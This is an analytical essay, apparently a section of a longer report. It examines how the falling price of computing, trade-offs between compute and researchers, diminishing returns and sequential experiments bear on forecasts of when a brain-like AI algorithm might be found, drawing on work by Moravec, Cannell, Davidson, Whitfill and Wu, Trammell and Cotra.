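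Scale may matter more than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought points to two studies that found larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

Larger runs can also make a discovery easier to recognise. As Forethought notes, a method with a small advantage at low compute may lose to an older one that people have tuned for years. With enough compute, its advantage becomes so large that even a crude version wins, so researchers need less judgment to spot it. Some improvements barely show up in small tests. Patel and Han argue that much work on model design was valuable mainly because it stopped large runs from breaking down or running out of memory,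 problems that small runs rarely have. In their small-scale tests, better data produced a 12-fold gain in efficiency from 2019 to 2025, while better model designs produced only a 3.7-fold gain. They warn that the balance may differ for large models, which are less sensitive to poor data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that better data explains most of the gains attributed to algorithms.

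The Transformer is still a success for small experiments. It provided most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, and the experiments that introduced it would cost less than $100 at October 2026 prices for rented computing. It was easy to find at that size because it already performed far better than the LSTM. Nobody knows how many methods researchers have tried and dropped that had worse results on small models but better scaling exponents.

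### Whether toy models are enough

Byrnes expects researchers to develop the missing algorithm on toy models, very small systems used to test an idea on simple tasks. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that training a human-level AI with that algorithm will take a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his figure is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or a fiftieth of a brain-scale run. He expects each training run to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks.

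If he is right, the curves for today's language models are of little use for predicting the new algorithm's progress, because it would have its own curve. Researchers could also test versions of it much faster than language models. Byrnes finds some support in the work of Gundlach and colleagues. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the efficiency of language models' core learning method has improved less than tenfold since 2018. He takes this as a sign that once people know what they are trying to build, they soon get close to the best way of building it. He expects that getting from the first version clearly relevant to human-level AI to superhuman AI would take at most about 30 person-years of research. He admits that one case from language models is not strong evidence.

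Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that weaker versions of the new algorithm would come first. An early version might need 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, so it would first succeed on a huge cluster. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming card, somebody with a very large cluster would have a system that could automate large parts of AI research. Developers could also make the early versions useful sooner by combining them with language models. Greenblatt doubts that a simple central idea implies quick development. He argues that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet building one took many years of research.

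Byrnes thinks few people would notice the early versions, because a new approach attracts attention and money only when it does something language models can't. He expects most of the work to happen before that point, while the algorithm still looks like a niche method with a few enthusiasts.

Each view implies a problem for trial and error. If Greenblatt is right, researchers can build on a partly correct design because it does better than a wrong one, but they may need an enormous cluster to see the difference. If Byrnes is right, each trial needs little compute, but a nearly correct design may look much like a failure. Trials would then give researchers little guidance, and they would have to rely more on theory, such as a better understanding of the brain.

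### A fixed size or a moving one

The date when brain-scale runs become cheap matters most if an informative experiment always takes about 10^24 FLOP. In that case, if price-performance improved by 49% a year, a laboratory with a constant budget could run about seven times as many experiments after five years.

The outlook reverses if the compute needed for an informative experiment keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as it did for the published experiments in Barnett's sample. After five years the same budget would pay for only a fourteenth as many experiments, and the laboratory would have to raise its spending by 70% a year to keep the number constant. Brain-scale compute would then have no special significance, because experiments would outgrow it. In one version of their economic model, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu assume that experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs.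 Barnett's data suggest that experiments grow more slowly than that, since Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year.

In Byrnes's view, the necessary experiments are smaller than a brain-scale run, and many groups can already afford them. If so, the price of compute is no longer holding back the search, and forecasters cannot use future price declines to predict when the search will succeed.

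## How far computing and researchers can replace each other

If the price of computing falls a hundredfold while the number of researchers stays the same, each researcher has a hundred times as much computing. How much faster they make discoveries depends on how well computing can replace researchers. In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec whether AI would advance faster if somebody fired most of the researchers and gave their computers to the rest. Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would make each remaining researcher's computer 100 times as powerful, putting them about seven years ahead. But he expected the political fallout to cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic progress would still speed up, since the remaining researchers would each have ten times as much computing.

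### Moravec's four scenarios

Moravec then worked through an example in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, human-level AI requires 10^8 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. If 1,000 researchers have a workstation each, they succeed in about year 20, when an ordinary workstation becomes powerful enough. In the other scenarios, the field fires some of the researchers and buys the rest bigger machines. The last column of the table gives the number of researchers multiplied by the number of years.

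| Researchers | Computing for each, in workstations | Year of human-level AI | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

These dates hold only if the remaining researchers can make all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec didn't think ten people could, because many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." Even if they managed it, their AI would cost $10 million a year to run, and few jobs would be worth that much.

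In his figures, the fired researchers' salaries also go unspent. If the field spent that money on computers, 500 researchers would each have three workstations' worth of computing instead of two, and ten would each have 199 instead of 100. That would bring the dates forward by only another six months to a year.

The larger omission is a link between the number of researchers and the number of discoveries. Hanson wanted to know how many trials the search needed, what each one cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. He wrote that it would be even better to have a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of machines and people. He added that if crowding never made researchers less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap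 enough.

### A production function

Economists who study AI research now often use this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is compute and L is labour. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), so a higher ρ makes it easier to replace one input with the other. When ρ is above zero, compute and labour are substitutes, and adding either one can raise output without limit. When ρ is below zero, they are complements, and a fixed amount of one limits output no matter how much of the other is added. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). Output then has no ceiling, but each addition of one input alone raises it by less.

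The table shows the factor by which research output rises when compute grows and labour stays fixed, with α set to 0.5 and K and L both starting at 1.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 2 times the compute | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

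Doubling compute has nearly the same effect in every row, so it is hard to tell the rows apart by studying small changes. The differences become large only after a hundredfold increase. A laboratory with a fixed budget would have to wait more than eleven years for chips to become cheap enough to provide that much compute. Its research would then be ten times as productive if ρ is 0, but only twice as productive if ρ is −1.

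The formula also gives a different answer from Moravec's. With equal weights and equal prices, the best split of the money between researchers and machines is even, which is where his example starts. At ρ = 0, firing half the researchers and spending all the savings on computers would lower research output by 13%. In Moravec's example, firing people brings human-level AI sooner because it arrives when one researcher's machine reaches 10^8 MIPS, and the remaining researchers' bigger machines reach that power earlier. The formula counts only total compute, so a thousand workstations count the same as ten supercomputers with the same combined power. To represent his example, it would also have to include the power of each researcher's machine.

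Most recent papers examine how much faster research would go if AI systems supplied vastly more labour while compute stayed fixed. Cheap computing is the reverse case, in which compute grows and labour stays fixed. If compute and labour have equal weights, the table also covers the case of more labour, with "labour" in place of "compute".

### What four companies bought

The first attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research came from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Nobody outside these companies can observe their research output directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from what the companies bought as prices changed. If a company gets its research done at the lowest possible cost, then

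ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, the company buys ten times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of its budget stays the same. If σ is 0.5, it buys only about three times as much, so compute's share falls. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much, so the share rises.

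Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought much more of it. From this response, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. With that σ and α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the output of a fixed staff by about 35.

They then tried a version in which K is the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute for its training runs. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. In this version σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions, so adding more of one would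 achieve nothing without more of the other. Cheaper chips would not raise the number of frontier-scale experiments if companies made their training runs larger in proportion.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they estimated, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. They acknowledge that the frontier-experiment result could be badly wrong because of this assumption.

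Their other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and office staff. Reliable pay figures exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit, so they filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company used. The method assumes that companies chose the cheapest mix of chips and people, which is doubtful for firms that were hiring as fast as they could.

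Whitfill and Wu report that their results hold up qualitatively under every check they tried, which is true of the frontier-experiment version but less so of the total-compute version. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the total-compute elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. They also note that if the total-compute version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely.

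### Why compute may matter less than the formula implies

Some critics of a fast intelligence explosion use an elasticity estimated elsewhere in the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7, or a ρ of roughly −0.4. If AI research works the same way, adding AI researchers without more compute could speed it up at most about sixfold.

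Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His most direct objection is that the ceiling is implausibly low. A practically unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, learn more from small ones, stop failing runs early and speed up every piece of code. He points out that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. After discussing such improvements with AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible.

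He also doubts that the manufacturing estimates apply so far outside the conditions in which they were made. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Studies over longer periods also find that inputs replace each other more easily, perhaps because firms eventually find ways to use more of whatever is plentiful.

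Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This helps only if researchers can learn from experiments at that level. If they need experiments close in size to the latest training run, and that run grows to use all the available compute, the number of experiments does not rise. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the largest runs grew faster than total compute and the world could therefore run fewer frontier-scale experiments.

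That reply is weaker for individual companies than for the world. A company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can still put half of it into 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the full size. The leading companies may therefore have been able to run as many large experiments as before, while everyone else could run fewer.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within that range, a shortage of compute would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Even allowing for limits on compute, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note, and the range for ρ is Davidson's judgement rather than a measurement.

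### Eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet

The history of AI research offers another argument against a strongly negative ρ. One of Davidson's readers estimated that compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, while the number of frontier researchers had grown by three or four. By that estimate, compute per researcher had risen at least 10,000-fold.

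If the two inputs were in balance in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, then after a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher, doubling compute again would raise research output by only 1.5%. Companies would by now be spending most of their money on people, but they are spending far more on chips than ever. At ρ = −0.2, the same doubling would still add about 9%. Davidson found this objection to the simple version of the formula convincing, and said it moved him further towards values above −0.2.

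The objection is much weaker if the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments, because their number has not grown by anything close to eight orders of magnitude. It also assumes that researchers in 2012 had about as much compute as they could use. If they had far too little, much of the later growth in compute only made up the shortage.

Computing may replace researchers more easily than researchers can replace computing. Millions of brilliant researchers sharing one abacus could test almost nothing, but a few researchers with enormous amounts of compute could run every test at full size and let a program search for new designs. Davidson gives the example of evolution, which produced intelligence without researchers. But evolution used the equivalent of a vast amount of compute, so the example shows only that compute can replace researchers in principle. If shortages of compute do more harm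 than shortages of people, the argument from cheap computing is stronger than the argument for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even when more compute produces more research, more research may not produce the same rate of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and data. After they have made the easy improvements, the next one takes more work. Economists describe this with a second formula:

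rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and R is research effort, as given by the production function. The constant δ sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. For efficiency to keep doubling every year, research effort must double every year if the return is 1, and quadruple every year if it is 0.5.

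Estimates of the return are close to 1 but uncertain. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty ranges included values below 1. When they used the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute instead, they estimated a return of about 0.96. Both measures miss some of the effort, since ideas spread between fields and between universities and companies.

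A return above 1 matters to people who expect an intelligence explosion, because each improvement would then more than make up for the extra work that the next one requires. This happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but his model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Ho and Whitfill considered a case in which compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed. This cuts the return to extra AI labour by two-thirds, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

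### What cheaper chips would add by themselves

Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers into one measure of research effort. They show that if a company buys the cheapest mix, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

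These figures give a rough idea of what falling prices could do alone. If the other two-thirds all goes on compute, a laboratory with a constant budget and staff would increase its research effort by about 30% a year at Epoch AI's rate of 49% more compute per dollar each year. Cunningham and colleagues assume a return to research of 1, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency would also grow by about 30% a year. They take the recent rate to be a tripling every year, while companies roughly tripled both their staff and their compute. Cheaper chips alone would take about four years to triple efficiency.

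This calculation favours cheap computing in two ways. It assumes that compute keeps its two-thirds weight, but if ρ is negative, that weight would shrink as compute became plentiful. It also counts all compute as useful, whether or not it is used for experiments of an informative size.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues' own question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

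return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On this scale the last quantity is about 6.5. With a return to research of 1, the middle quantity has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

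The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high, because it relies on the engineers' own estimates. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

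But the threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. At 2.5-fold a year, another estimate they list, the threshold is 18%. They also expect the gain in research from each point to keep rising, so a result below the threshold today is weak evidence that next year's will be below it too.

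### Steps that have to wait

All these formulas allow arbitrarily fast progress, given enough research effort at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. More effort speeds up research only if people can divide the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results.

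Training consists of many steps that must happen in order, because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the last one. The example run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP takes just under nine days on a thousand chips. If each experiment depends on the outcome of the one before, a laboratory can complete about 40 in a year. With ten times as many chips, it could run ten such series at once, but each series would still advance by about 40 experiments a year. Spreading one run over more chips shortens it only up to a point, and shortening it further requires faster chips rather than cheaper ones.

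The people or AI agents who design the experiments also have to coordinate, so that their plans don't overlap and they learn from each other's results. Copies of one AI model can share code and notes instantly, which should help, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

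Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can work usefully at once. If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual formulas still hold. If they improve more slowly, an intelligence explosion would be slower, or progress might speed up once and then continue at a steady rate. Trammell thinks a lack of people and equipment has usually limited research more than this cap on useful researchers has. Cheaper computing could therefore keep helping for some time before the cap became the tighter limit, but nobody has measured how high the cap is.

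### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to do this, but recognise that it would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of human researchers would cost less. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

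The survey would probably measure the weight α better than it measures how well one input replaces the other. In the table above, doubling compute raises output by 41% at ρ = 0 and by 33% at ρ = −1, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the cases better, because output would be about 3.2 times as high at ρ = 0 and 1.8 times as high at ρ = −1.

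Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the amounts spent on researchers, data, experiments and running AI for research, with staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. They also want the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. Outsiders have no data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, and that spending seems to be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

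Ho and Whitfill also propose giving researchers random compute budgets and counting the useful innovations each group finds. They would also test whether methods developed on small training runs still work on large ones. If most do, a shortage of compute is less of an obstacle. Another proposed experiment would vary the algorithm and the training data separately to measure how much of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data.

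Trammell suggests measuring crowding by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. Researchers could see at what size extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Without a fixed time, the problem would also get harder as the agents used up the easy improvements.

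Outside researchers could afford to run most of these tests on small models. Ho and Whitfill point out that checking whether an innovation works at the frontier takes a frontier-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

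## Forecasts made by counting the trials

Around 2015 Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, estimated how many trials the search would take and what each would require, as Hanson had asked. He was replying online to Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Wei Dai worried that a laboratory with only one brain's worth of hardware might wait years to find out whether a single design could learn, which is too slow for trial and error. He asked whether the search would need ten or a hundred times as much hardware.

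### A million artificial lifetimes

Cannell started from the history of convolutional networks, the kind AlexNet used. He supposed that about 100 researchers had worked on them full time for 40 years, each testing 10 designs a year:

100 researchers × 40 years × 10 designs = 40,000 trials

On this guess, it took 40,000 trials to get from perceptrons, the simple neural networks of the 1950s, to networks that see well. Cannell multiplied by roughly 20 to cover the rest of intelligence and rounded the result up to a million. Each trial would be an artificial lifetime of ten years, and each of those years would take 10 GPU-years of computing:

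1,000,000 lifetimes × 10 years × 10 GPUs = 100 million GPU-years

At $1,000 per GPU-year, or 11 cents an hour, the bill is $100 billion. This price assumes that the laboratory buys gaming cards and builds its own data centre. Cannell had earlier used $1 an hour, about nine times as much.

The figure of 10 GPUs is harder to accept. Elsewhere in the exchange, Cannell equated a brain with 1,000 GPUs of the time, each doing about 10^12 FLOP/s. That would make the search cost a hundred times more, or $10 trillion. The lower figure may come from his expectation that very efficient future technology would match a brain with 10^13 FLOP/s or less, which is about 10 GPUs. But researchers would not have such efficient software while still looking for the algorithm, so the higher figure seems better for estimating the cost of the search.

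Cannell also priced every trial as full-size, though he expected most early trials to use small networks, as they had in vision research. If 99% of the million trials needed only a thousandth of a lifetime's compute, the search would cost as much as about 11,000 full-size trials, or $110 billion instead of $10 trillion.

The number of trials is the weakest part of the calculation. Cannell offered no data for the 40,000 and no reason for the factor of 20. Trials also differ in how much can be discovered from them. Real and colleagues' programs trained about 300,000 small networks, over seven times Cannell's figure for the field's whole history, and found only variations on a design that people already had. People had produced that design with far fewer trials because they could change anything about it.

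### The limit from evolution

Moravec based his estimate on biology. He told Hanson that evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including all the failures, and that engineers had already repeated much of that progress. He thought information technology was repeating the evolution of nervous systems about ten million times faster, because hundreds of thousands of workers kept making small contributions and occasionally large ones. The large ones depended partly on luck, which is why he mentioned lottery tickets.

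The limit shows that blind search can succeed in a finite number of attempts, but it is not useful for planning a budget. At $30,000 each, 10^18 brain-scale runs would cost 3 × 10^22 dollars, or nearly 300 million years of the world's current economic output. If prices fell tenfold every six years or so, it would take about 69 years for 10^18 trials to cost what Cannell's million would cost today.

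Counting each of evolution's experiments as a brain-scale run greatly overstates the computation involved, since most of the animals had tiny brains. Survival is also a poor test of an animal's brain, because a clever animal can starve or drown. Researchers can measure a model's performance directly and change the part that seems to be at fault, so they should need far fewer attempts, but nobody knows how many fewer. A forecaster could choose any number between a million and 10^18 without contradicting the evolutionary record.

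### The bill at newer prices

At 1,000 GPUs per brain, one of Cannell's ten-year lifetimes takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as the example run priced earlier. The table shows the cost of a million runs under different assumptions.

| Run and price | One run | A million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell, 10 GPUs per brain, about 2015 | $100,000 | $100 billion |
| Cannell, 1,000 GPUs per brain, about 2015 | $10 million | $10 trillion |
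| 3 × 10^23 FLOP, LessWrong estimate for 2025 | $200,000 | $200 billion |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP, LessWrong forecast for 2030 | $30,000 | $30 billion |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP, H100 rent in October 2026 | $571,000 | $571 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP, H100 rent in October 2026 | $1.9 million | $1.9 trillion |

Between Cannell's estimate and the LessWrong one, the price of computing the same lifetime fell 50-fold in about ten years. Part of the drop comes from using shorter numbers, since Cannell counted 32-bit operations. The $200 billion is about four times what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, which is huge but no longer absurd. If 10 of Cannell's GPUs match a brain, each run would now cost about $2,000, and all one million runs would cost about $2 billion. OpenAI could have paid for that in 2024 out of its research budget.

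A buyer with enough money for the runs would still have to find the chips. At 40% of peak speed, a million runs of 3 × 10^23 FLOP take 208 billion H100-hours. Epoch AI put OpenAI's fleet at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and a fleet of that size would need 14 years to do the work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that AI chips worldwide had reached the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. All of them together would need about 19 months, or over five years if each run took 10^24 FLOP. Trying to rent even a tenth of them would drive up the price.

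Smaller searches are already possible. If OpenAI devoted half its fleet to the 3 × 10^23 FLOP runs, it could complete about 36,000 of them in a year. That is close to the 40,000 trials that Cannell attributed to four decades of vision research.

### Twelve rounds a year

More money can't remove the delay from running experiments one after another. If each round of designs depends on earlier results that take a month to get, a laboratory gets twelve rounds a year, whether it tests ten designs in each round or ten thousand.

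Cannell noted that a GPU works efficiently only when it runs many copies of a network together. One card could update 100 copies of a billion-synapse network 10 times a second, but it could update a single copy only about 50 times a second, a twentieth as much work in total. Copies that share their parameters can also pool what they learn, so a hundred copies running at human speed would gather ten years of experience in 37 days. Cannell thought a realistic brain-sized network would take 100,000 GPUs to run this way, more than the biggest supercomputers of the time had, and probably more than engineers could link together efficiently.

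In Cannell's account of vision research, each researcher tested 10 designs a year for 40 years, so up to 400 designs could be tested in sequence, each informed by the one before. Running the million trials in 400 successive rounds of 2,500 would take 33 years at twelve rounds a year, or about ten years if a laboratory cut each trial to nine days. Quick tests on small models would shorten this further, provided that they identify the right designs.

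Even a laboratory with a great many chips probably could not skip the rounds and test everything at once, because there are too many possibilities. Trammell works through an extreme version. If a model has ten trillion parameters and each is a single bit, there are 2^(10^13) possible models. Merely storing them would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Training finds good parameters with far less computation than testing every model would take, but possible designs multiply in the same way. Zoph and Le's search for a recurrent cell, one small component of a network, already had 6 × 10^16 possibilities.

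### Putting a date on it

Most forecasters who rely on cheap computing give odds for a date and point to the falling price, rather than counting trials. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of undated slides whose newest data are from 2014, Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it never happens. The next slides show Moravec's chart of computer power, with the power that $1,000 buys doubling every 18 months.

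Sutton has kept to these odds. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), from the Canadian institute where he works, reports that he gave a one-in-four chance by 2030 and expected the odds to rise steeply each year after that as computing got cheaper. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, an interview from early 2025, repeats both figures. Sutton also told BetaKit that he did not think language models would lead to "full intelligence". His forecast, like the argument from cheap computing, is therefore about methods that researchers still have to find.

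The odds Sutton repeated don't fit his reasoning very well. In 2014, a 25% chance of success by 2030 meant about 1.8% a year. By 2025 only five years were left, so the same 25% meant 5.6% a year. If the chance of success by 2040 is 50%, the yearly chance after 2030 is 4.0%. His odds as of 2025 therefore implied that the yearly chance would fall after 2030, although he expected cheaper computing to raise it. He presumably meant them as round figures and didn't calculate them.

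In the slides, Sutton also extrapolated from the recent improvement in Go programs and projected a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017, eight years early, after its developers added neural networks to the search methods that had driven the earlier improvement.

Cannell made a bolder forecast in 2022, with a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032. He ranked animal brains and AI systems by ability and found that the ranking roughly followed the compute each had used in learning. By his estimates, a honeybee's brain uses 10^17 FLOP in its life, a raven's 2 × 10^22 and a human's 10^25, while GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 to train. He extrapolated the growth in training compute and projected that AI would become as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. He accepted that this might require new algorithms, but thought the main obstacle to finding them was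 usually the cost of the hardware needed to test ideas.

The ranking reflects Cannell's own judgement rather than measurement, including his placement of a program that plays Minecraft somewhere between a cat and a raven. His estimate of the computation in a human lifetime had also risen by a factor of at least 30 since his exchange with Wei Dai. A million lifetimes at 10^25 FLOP each would cost $19 trillion at October 2026 rental prices. Cannell did not repeat the count of trials, so his later forecast is based on the size of the largest run and gives little indication of how many runs a search would take.

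The LessWrong commenter who priced the run at $200,000 was more cautious. A sceptic had seen no reason to expect a new kind of AI within five or ten years if language models stalled, because neuroscientists had long studied the brain without finding its algorithm. The commenter replied that researchers could only now afford many runs at the scale of a human lifetime, and that investment in AI research was growing fast. The commenter thought these reasons alone should not put the chance of a new kind of AI within ten years above about 25%, but that progress in language models would raise it, partly because a new method could build on them.

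These forecasts are easier to compare as yearly chances. The table assumes that the chance stays constant over each period.

| Forecast | Stated odds | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Argument stated by Shulman and Sandberg | Probable within 20 years of cheap hardware | Over 3.4% |
| Sutton, as of 2014 | 25% by 2030 | 1.8% |
| Sutton, in BetaKit, 2025 | 25% by 2030 | 5.6% |
| Cannell, 2022 | 75% by 2032 | 12.9% |
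| LessWrong comment, 2025 | At most about 25% within ten years | At most 2.8% |

Apart from Cannell's, the estimates all lie within a factor of about three of each other. But this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because none of these people derived the odds from a measured rate of discovery.

### Cotra's forecast six years later

Cotra's report made its assumptions explicit, so readers can check them one at a time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the report, concludes that most of these assumptions held up well. The event she forecast has not happened yet, so the reviewer compares her median date, in the early 2050s, with what forecasters currently expect, and thinks it now looks too late.

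The review relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of such forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending growth and the price of compute, but she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected it to reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.3 a year, and the measured factor was about 3. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to forecast that effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that gap compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

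Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because nobody could yet measure improvement on that task directly. According to the review, progress is slower on an easy task like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than at the frontier.

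When Crox put the measured rates into an updated version of the model, the date moved to 2030. A forecaster who knew the exact price of computing could still have been wrong by two decades. Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance that the date would be as early as forecasters' current median. One critic, Marius Hobbhahn, had blamed such overconfidence on the use of single fixed values for uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress.

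### If compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen if AI companies had to expand their compute more slowly. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

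In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments:

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

Here e measures how the time horizon responds to training compute. It is estimated at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The return to research, r, is close to 1. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

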